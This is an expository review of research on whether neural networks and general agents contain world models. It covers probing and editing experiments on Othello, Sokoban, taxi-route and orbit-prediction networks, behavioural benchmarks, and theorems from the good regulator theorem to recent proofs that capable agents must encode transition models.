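Suppose a counter starts at the left end of a row of five squares. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, and it can't leave the row. A network receives the moves so far and predicts which moves are legal next. The state is the counter's current square.

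A lookup table that stored the right answer for every list of moves would be perfectly consistent, because any two lists that end on the third square have the same legal moves. But nothing in the table would represent the third square. Each of the 14,411 legal lists of ten moves would have its own entry, and editing one entry wouldn't change the others.

A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself. The counter's square is 1 plus the number of right moves minus the number of left moves, so a probe could calculate it from a network that only copies its input. Researchers therefore train the same probe on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, and compare the results.

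A set of local rules can pass the first two tests. One rule might allow a left move only if the last two moves include more rights than lefts. After "right, stay" the counter is on the second square, and the rule correctly allows a left move. After "right, right, left" the counter is on the same square, but the rule forbids a left move. With many such rules, a network could be right most of the time. A probe could use the active rules to estimate the square, and switching a rule off would change the network's predictions. The fault appears only when somebody compares the network's predictions after different histories that lead to the same state.

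### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, each move places a disc and turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of moves, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When they left all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the error rate was still 0.02% on games with any opening, so the network hadn't just memorised games.

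They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A two-layer probe was wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network and 26.2% on one with random weights, so its low error depended on what the network had learned in training. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, was wrong at least 20% of the time even on the trained network.

To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, 0.12 moves per case were wrong or missing, compared with 2.68 when they made no edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 compared with 2.59), which can't have been in the network's training data.

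The linear probe had failed because it was trained to predict the wrong variable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Working out whether the disc is black or white requires combining this with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. A linear probe trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time. Adding one vector to the activations was enough to change a disc's represented owner, with 0.10 errors per case.

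Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use simpler rules when few squares are empty. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it probably uses both the board and some shortcuts.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier work provided.

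### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

The Othello network continues games, but winning is not its goal. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that does have a goal. It plays the puzzle Sokoban, in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was model-free, meaning it had no component designed to predict the environment. Its recurrent network stored 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board.

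For each square, one probe used those 32 numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes that received the raw board. When drawn as arrows, their outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the agent first formed a blocked route and then replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate.

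Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. Rerouting a box was harder and succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

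This is good evidence that the agent plans, but weaker evidence that it has a general transition model, because the probes decode the results the agent expects from its own plan. A planner's model should also predict the result of an action that someone else proposes. The agent could see the whole board, so it had no hidden state to estimate.

### The shape of a belief

When the state is hidden, a probe should find a belief state. Suppose a process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point. The next digit could be the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random one. The Bayes filter gives these beliefs:

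| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one possibility. With no digits seen, the belief is at the centre. After "1, 0" it is halfway along a side, and after "0, 1" it is at a corner. All three beliefs give the next digit the same chance of being a 1, but for the digit after that, the chance is 1/2, 3/4 and 0 respectively. A network that kept only its forecast of the next digit would represent all three beliefs as the same point.

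In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on processes of this kind. The possible beliefs about one process, Mess3, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. A linear fit from the network's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal, including on data left out of the fit. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre.

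Mess3 can't show whether the network represents more than its forecast of the next symbol, because each belief in Mess3 gives a different forecast. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same forecast. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The whole belief appeared only when they combined the network's layers.

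These networks were tiny, with three to five hidden states to track, and the researchers didn't edit the beliefs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, did so in six ordinary language models with up to nine billion parameters. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from a hidden process, using 40 processes in all, most of them newly invented. Each model had to work out the process from the prompt. Linear probes then recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled beliefs scored very low.

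When Balcells and colleagues replaced the model's belief at the last ten letters with another, its next prediction moved towards what the new belief implied. When they edited the later layers, the prediction was often about as accurate as an unedited model's. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

Some of the high R² doesn't require tracking a hidden state, because probes also scored surprisingly well on text in which each letter depended at most on the one before. The edits also might work only through the next forecast, which is part of the belief. The researchers changed the rest of the belief and could read the change in later layers, but they don't know whether that change affects predictions further ahead.

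Other follow-ups cover how networks build beliefs and how far the result extends. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that the middle layers of a transformer trained on Mess3 contain a different fractal from the true one. Attention builds this middle-layer fractal by adding up the effects of past tokens, with less weight on distant ones. Only the final representation matches the beliefs. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves the test from artificial sequences to text that resembles ordinary language.

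Another obstacle is that the full belief about a building with 30 doors would need far more numbers than a network has activations. If the doors are independent, though, 30 separate probabilities are enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) investigates whether networks divide up their representations this way.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Many consistency tests only check whether a network's next move is legal, which can be far too easy. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking anything, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

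Two stricter tests compare the continuations a network accepts after each of two histories. If two histories lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should recognise the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

To apply these tests, they trained transformers on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The three training sets contained shortest routes, shortest routes under varied traffic, and random walks. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

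| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Treats the same state alike | Recognises what separates different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first network found the shortest route in 97% of new trips. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the network usually accepted different continuations for each.

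Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The faults mattered when the networks had to handle detours. Replacing 1% of the first network's choices with random legal turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when detours replaced 75% of its turns.

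Training data made a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games, whose board representation researchers had read and edited, did well on both consistency tests and handled forced moves, but a network trained on championship games failed. Expert games and efficient taxi routes cover only a small part of the possible games and routes, so a network can predict them well with rules that work only on that part.

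### Orbits without gravity

A network might track a state well enough for its original task and still not use it for a new one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this by training a network further on small sets of examples whose answers depend only on the state. If the network has learned to represent inputs by their state, it should give inputs that share a state the same answer on the new task.

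Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test, the researchers searched for a formula that described the predicted forces. Newton's law makes force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search returned a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and did not include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

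Othello networks did poorly on this kind of test too. A trained transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for giving the same answer to histories that led to the same board, no better than an untrained one at 0.71. Networks that Vafa and colleagues trained to draw the board often drew a wrong board that had the right legal moves. The networks seemed to group boards by which moves could come next.

On the row of five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 and a recurrent network 0.78. This may be because a transformer can reread the whole list of moves at each step, so it relies less than a recurrent network on keeping a complete state at any one point.

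### Tests that need no access to the network

Companies rarely let outsiders inspect the activations of their best models, but anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues propose a behavioural test called WorldTest in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025). An agent first explores an unfamiliar environment with no goal or reward, and may restart it at will. It then attempts a specific task in a changed version of that environment, and can do well only if it has learned how the environment works.

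AutumnBench applies this to 43 small grid worlds, each with three tasks: filling in a hidden part of a scene, noticing when a rule changes, and reaching a target arrangement. The agent doesn't know the exact task while it explores, so a policy memorised for one reward is little help.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. People had nearly perfect scores and did better than the models in every environment and on every kind of task. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt.

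The models also explored differently from people. People spent about a quarter of their distinct actions on restarting or waiting to see what happened, while every model spent less than 7%. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would. Models often kept to a rule they had inferred even when they detected evidence against it.

Those scores are a poor guide to current models. ARC-AGI-3 also puts agents in unfamiliar interactive games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. One common fault, which ARC Prize calls "True Local Effect, False World Model", resembles the bundle of local rules. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 has since solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. It is ahead of Anthropic's Fable-class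 models, which scored around 20%.

These tests measure whether an agent can learn a new environment as it goes. The Othello and taxi experiments test what a network learned in training, so a model could do well on one kind and badly on the other.

### Answers to the negative results

Those who think networks do hold world models can attribute the failures to particular training data and designs. Results from the taxi network trained on random walks and the Othello network trained on random games support this reply. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the cause of the orbit result in the network's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it learns most readily. Vafa and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 experiment in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

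A second reply is that the tests may check for the wrong model, as the first linear probes did in Othello. A network could predict orbits without Newton's law of gravity, as Kepler did using ellipses. The force on a planet also depends on the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network had little chance to learn that mass from positions. But this explains only part of the failure, because a network that didn't know the masses could still have found that force falls with the square of the distance.

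A similar objection applies to the taxi scores. A network trained on shortest routes learns to give a low probability to legal turns that no efficient driver would take, which lowers its score on the test for telling states apart. The objection doesn't explain why the network treats the same intersection differently depending on the route taken to reach it, or why it performs so badly on detours.

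Sceptics also question the positive results, because a probe finds the variable that the researcher chose, and an edit can succeed even if the network relies on many other rules. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies, one of an Othello network and one of a network doing mathematics, that found "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent model.

An experiment that combined all three criteria would test both sides' claims more strictly. The random-walk taxi network is a good candidate, because a probe finds the location in its activations 99% of the time, but the network treats routes to the same state alike only half the time. A researcher could take two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination, and swap the activations that represent location. If the network navigates by that location, the swap should change nothing, and inserting the location of a different intersection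 should change every later turn to suit the new place, even after a detour.

A sceptic should accept that the network has a world model if such edits worked regardless of the route taken there, and if the network also used the same location when it learned a new task, such as estimating distances. A defender should give up the claim for that network if, despite varied training data and a probe for the right variable, the edits changed only the next turn or had different effects after different routes.

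## Whether capable agents must have a world model

Probing and editing can show whether a particular network has a world model. Several researchers have instead tried to prove that any agent above some level of ability must have one, whatever its design.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from an agent that keeps sensing and acting without any explicit representation of its surroundings (as summarised in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). A cleaning robot that turns whenever it bumps into something can cover a floor this way. If somebody moves a chair, the robot has no map to update and just turns when it hits the chair in its new place.

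Richens and colleagues accept that model-free agents have largely supported Brooks's view, since some now handle a wide range of tasks. But they cite evidence that such agents, including the Othello and Sokoban networks, contain implicit models.

### The good regulator theorem

An older result seems to rule out Brooks's view. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains what they proved. The state of a system varies at random, a regulator observes it and picks an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible (minimises its entropy) and uses no unnecessary randomness.

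Suppose a heating system observes whether the day is cold, mild or hot, and then picks a setting. If it used two settings on cold days and they led to different room temperatures, it could do better by always using the one that leads to the more common temperature. A good regulator therefore never gets two temperatures from the same weather. If two settings lead to the same temperature, choosing between them at random is unnecessary, so it uses only one. The theorem proves only that the regulator's setting is a fixed function of the weather.

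Conant and Ashby call the function from the system's state to the regulator's action a model, but that function can be constant. If closing the shutters keeps a room at 15°C in any weather, a regulator that always closes them is good, though its behaviour contains no information about the weather. A regulator counts as good if it keeps the outcome steady, whether or not the outcome is desirable, so a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F is good too. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so the regulator has no hidden state to estimate.

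*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes similar criticisms, that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that the proof doesn't clearly establish the main claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says that the theorem has inspired many researchers but that its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

John Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding a delay. In his version, the regulator receives evidence, stores a summary of it, and only later finds out which of several games it must play. Suppose the courier robot gathers evidence about whether a door is unlocked. Later it must choose between trying the door, which is worth 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't, and taking a detour worth λ. The robot should try the door if the probability that the door is unlocked is above λ.

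If λ is always 0.5, the robot can store the probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 as the same memory, because it tries the door in both cases. If λ might turn out to be 0.75, it has to store them differently. If λ could be any number between 0 and 1, every difference in probability affects some choice, so the memory has to determine the exact probability.

Wentworth's general result assumes that the regulator plays every game as well as possible, that any two different beliefs call for different choices in at least one game, and that the memory stores nothing unnecessary. Under these assumptions, the memory is equivalent to a belief state. The regulator must have a model because the possible tasks vary, and the more recent theorems also depend on this variety.

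### A model that even a doorstop has

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model, but weakens what "has" means. A regulator has a model in this sense if an observer can consistently describe it as holding and updating beliefs.

Here, a regulator is good if, from a suitable start, it follows a path that keeps it and its environment within a set of acceptable states forever. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer lists the environment states that can occur with it on these successful paths, and treats the list as the regulator's belief about its environment. These beliefs update consistently with each new sensor reading, because each step along a successful path leads to another point on a successful path.

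A doorstop meets this definition. It has only one internal state, so its "belief" that the door is in an acceptable position never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always start by building a model. Their theorem is compatible with most of what Brooks wanted, since an agent can succeed with a model that predicts nothing useful.

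### Bets that reveal a probability

Richens and colleagues look for a more substantial model, an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. They measure an agent's ability by the goals it can achieve. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a sequence might be to reach the kitchen eventually and then switch on the dishwasher at the next step. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

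An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best policy succeeds 50% of the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the full state, that there are finitely many states, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under these assumptions, someone can estimate the transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and recording its choices.

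Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. The courier robot's goal is to push it ten times and win a bet on how often it opens. The robot's first move commits it to betting either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times.

| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
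| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

A perfect agent switches bets at r = 7, which shows that the door opens about seven times in ten. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse bet if that bet's chance of winning is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate of how often the door opens could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

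In general, if the true transition probability is p, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For p = 0.5 and goals of depth n = 51, the bound on the model's error is 0.10 with no failures and 0.14 with a failure rate of 0.5. At a failure rate of 0.9 it is 0.32, but it falls to 0.10 if the goals have depth 501. So even an agent that does much worse than the best policy must have an accurate model if it keeps to that failure rate on deep enough goals.

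The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If p is 0.01, n is 51 and the agent never falls short, the error can be 0.02. That is twice the probability, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

Brooks's strategy fails in these bets because the robot must bet before it touches the door. If it could push the door ten times before betting, it would need only a counter. The theorem applies to agents that must make good choices before they can observe the outcome.

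### Short goals and imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a model if all its goals concern the very next state. Suppose the courier's goal is to be through a wall at the next step, and it can try either of two doors. It only needs to know which door is more likely to open. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, so we can't infer them from its choice. The theorem doesn't apply to the bump-and-turn cleaning robot for much the same reason.

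The experiment tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents were trained on recordings of random behaviour, and those with longer recordings could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound is useless here. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle.

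The method needs no access to a network's activations, so in principle an outsider could use it on a company's private model. Richens and colleagues leave it to future research to develop a version that works at the scale of such models.

### When the agent cannot see the state

The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn. The answer depends on whether the agent's goals concern the hidden state or only its observations.

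*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't see the state. The failure rate must now be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. With 50 pushes of a door that opens half the time, the error bound is 0.11 at a failure rate of 0 and 0.18 at a failure rate of 0.4.

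Suppose the state is hidden because the courier robot has no working sensors, and the robot must bet on how often the stiff door will open in ten pushes. After betting, it can move at random. With no time limit, it will eventually push the door ten times, though it won't know when it has. To pick the better bet, it still needs to know that the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

The robot's policy therefore contains the transition probability, even though the robot can't tell where it is. Only its first move requires skill. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and notes that it might not hold if the robot were penalized for taking longer, because wandering at random would no longer be the best policy.

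The result also depends on goals about hidden states. If every state produced the same observation and all the goals were about observations, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover those probabilities from the policy. People give agents both kinds of goal. "Lock the back door" is about the door itself, even if the robot can't check whether it's locked, while "get a confirmation page" is about an observation.

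### What memory has to keep

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers goals about observations. The agent bets on whether a particular observation will follow a particular sequence of actions, as in the tests of a predictive state representation. Its average regret over a mixture of bets must be low, but it doesn't have to do well on every bet.

Suppose the more likely answer to a bet has probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the less likely answer with probability w. Its regret, as a share of the best possible chance of winning, is then

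w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

Low regret is most informative about bets where one answer is much more likely than the other. With an average regret of 0.05, the agent can pick the less likely answer at most 5.6% of the time if the more likely answer has a probability of 0.9, but up to 27.5% of the time if that probability is only 0.55.

The same reasoning shows what the agent has to remember. Suppose a kitchen robot saw someone put a mug in either the left or the right cupboard, and both cupboards are now shut. Opening the left one will reveal the mug with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after the other. If the robot's memory is the same after both histories, it has to bet the same way in both cases, and its regret averages 0.44. Any agent with lower average regret on these two bets must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

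This doesn't generally reveal the hidden dynamics, because different hidden mechanisms can produce identical observations. Yes-or-no bets don't even reveal the probability of an observation, since an agent makes the same bet whether that probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore adds a choice between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the mug has a 0.62 chance of being on the left, and the lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent prefers betting on the mug to six of the ten lotteries, so the estimate is 0.6. The lottery serves the same purpose as the detour in the example of Wentworth's repair.

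In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover how observations follow from actions by questioning an agent that is optimal on a rich class of goals. They assume that an experimenter can reset the environment to recreate a history and question the agent about it repeatedly. Recreating the history approximately adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of samples needed. Resets are realistic for a software agent in a virtual machine, but much less so for a robot in an occupied building.

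### Two environments that look alike

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose one building has a door that opens when pushed, and another has an identical-looking door that must be pulled. The agent can see its own position and the door, but not which building it is in.

They prove that the agent's memory must differ between the two buildings when it reaches the door, provided the agent does nearly as well in each building as the best policy for that building. The proof also requires that every good route in both buildings leads to the door, that no action there is good in both, and that a wrong action reduces the expected reward by at least a certain amount. If the same button opened the door in both buildings, the agent could have the same memory in both.

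To test this, Yamin and colleagues built a small grid world called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent's goal is at the end of either the upper or lower arm. In some episodes, the controls for up and down are swapped. The researchers used a probe to try to predict from each agent's activations whether the controls were swapped.

| Agent | Success | Probe accuracy after returning to the fork |
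|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% |
| Window of the last three steps | 88% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, given positions | 75% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, given positions and actions | 78% | 100% |

The probe did no better than chance on any of these agents on the first visit to the fork, because nothing in the corridor reveals the controls and an agent has to try an arm to learn them. The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have got by committing to either arm, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out.

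A memoryless agent that was told about the controls succeeded every time, but a recurrent agent given the same information succeeded only 78% of the time. The recurrent agents' failures may therefore come from difficulties in training them rather than from poor memory.

Yamin and colleagues also prove that someone could decode the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory, but only if the memory contains enough information to evaluate an extra set of goals. The values of those goals are predictions about the next state, so this condition nearly assumes the conclusion.

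In ForkWorld, a decoder that used the first recurrent agent's memory mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common state. For the agent with the three-step window, the error rates were 33% and 47%. That agent succeeded most often of the four, so better performance was not accompanied by a more readable model.

### Knowing causes

A transition model may not represent how parts of the environment affect one another. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

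Suppose an alarm and a lock always switch on at the same step. An agent that pursues goals in an unchanged building only needs to know that they switch on together. If somebody disconnects the alarm, the agent also needs to know whether the alarm triggers the lock or the reverse, because this determines whether the door will still lock. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

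Nayebi shows that an agent's bets can reveal the effects of its interventions, written P(s′ | s, do(a)), if confounding doesn't distort the transition probabilities. The bets can't generally reveal counterfactuals. Suppose a machine with a lamp tosses a hidden coin whenever somebody presses button A or B. In a plain machine, the lamp lights on heads whichever button the person pressed. In a crossed machine, it lights on heads after A and on tails after B.

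Each button lights the lamp half the time in both machines, so an agent can bet perfectly without knowing which machine it has. When A lights the lamp, B would have lit it too in the plain machine but not in the crossed one, and the agent can choose its actions successfully without knowing whether B would have.

### How broad the goals have to be

Richens and colleagues state their theorem for agents that can handle every goal up to some depth n, which no real agent can do. Their proof uses far fewer goals, about n for each transition. Cifuentes proves a version that needs only goals with two alternatives.

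For example, the courier might choose between "the next r pushes all open the door" and "the next push fails". If the door opens on 70% of pushes, three successes in a row (0.34) are more likely than one failure (0.30), but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. A perfect agent therefore chooses the successes when r = 3 and the failure when r = 4. Only a probability between 0.68 and 0.72 leads to both choices, so together they are enough to estimate the probability quite accurately.

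These goals are strange, however, because people ask a courier to deliver parcels, not to bet on how often a door will open. A robot could handle every ordinary request and still bet badly, and the theorem would not apply to it. Nayebi makes the more general point that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between situations its goals never test. For example, deliveries alone would not require the courier to remember that room 7 is blue.

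A defender of the theorem could reply that ordinary tasks often contain implicit bets, such as the choice between a stiff door and a detour. If a robot chose well across many deadlines and detours, its choices would reveal the probability that the door opens, much as the lotteries do. This seems right for doors and routes, which affect many deliveries, but it doesn't apply to anything that never affects them.

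An agent seems to need a model of whatever its goals involve. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that agents that carry out intentions expressed in language must have partial world models, which predict the results of the actions relevant to those intentions. In tests on tabletop robot tasks, partial models reduced the number of options a search had to consider and led to higher rewards than full models.

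### A world that holds still

The theorem also requires transition probabilities that never change. If somebody oils the stiff door after the robot's training, a fixed policy will still contain the old figure of 70%, and the robot will make bad bets. Yamin and colleagues relax this requirement a little by letting the environment differ between episodes, though it stays the same within each one.

A designer can sometimes restore the assumption by adding the cause of the change to the state, such as whether the door has been oiled, but only if the designer can list the possible changes. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that where learning the dynamics in advance isn't feasible, an agent has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks and will have to keep learning as it acts. Brooks's advice is most attractive in such environments, because the agent does better to observe again than to rely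 on outdated predictions.

The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is just as restrictive. The proof relies on the robot returning to the same door repeatedly. But a robot that knocks a glass off a shelf can't return to the state where the glass was whole, so the theorem doesn't cover breakages, falls down stairs or deleted files with no backup. An agent most needs to predict in these cases, because it can't safely learn by trying. Resets could help in a simulator, where an experimenter can put the glass back.

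### From "encoded" to "used"

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a transition model. They add that this doesn't show the agent uses such a model, for example to plan.

An outsider could work out an environment's transition probabilities from the answers of a lookup table, even though the table itself would predict nothing. The paper's 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 bets on each, a table would need 100,000 answers, plus directions for getting from every state to every other. It could then win as often as possible on every bet in the proof, and its answers would be enough to calculate the probabilities.

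This objection is weaker for an agent that can handle all goals, not just the few in the proof. By Cifuentes's formula, an environment of that size has roughly 2⁴⁰⁰ goals of depth two, even if each goal has at most two alternatives. No table could hold that many answers, so a network that did well on all these goals would have to compute the answers from something they share, and a transition model is the obvious candidate.

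That is an argument from economy, though, not part of the theorem. A real network does well on some goals and badly on others, so it could be using shortcuts like the taxi network's.

Evidence that an agent uses its model has to come from looking inside the agent. For example, when researchers edited the Sokoban agent's plan, it took the longer route. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because an agent that responds correctly to an edit is adapting to a change, which already implies a causal model. The warning seems too strong for the Sokoban experiment. The researchers didn't have to assume that the agent would respond correctly, because the experiment could have failed, as most of the random edits did.

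The difference between containing a model and using one also matters to designers. Richens and colleagues think their theorem removes a major reason for building model-free agents, since learning a model is unavoidable. But if training on varied goals puts the necessary information into the policy anyway, a designer could conclude that a separate model may be unnecessary. The designer would then need other reasons to build one, such as learning from less data or letting people inspect its predictions.
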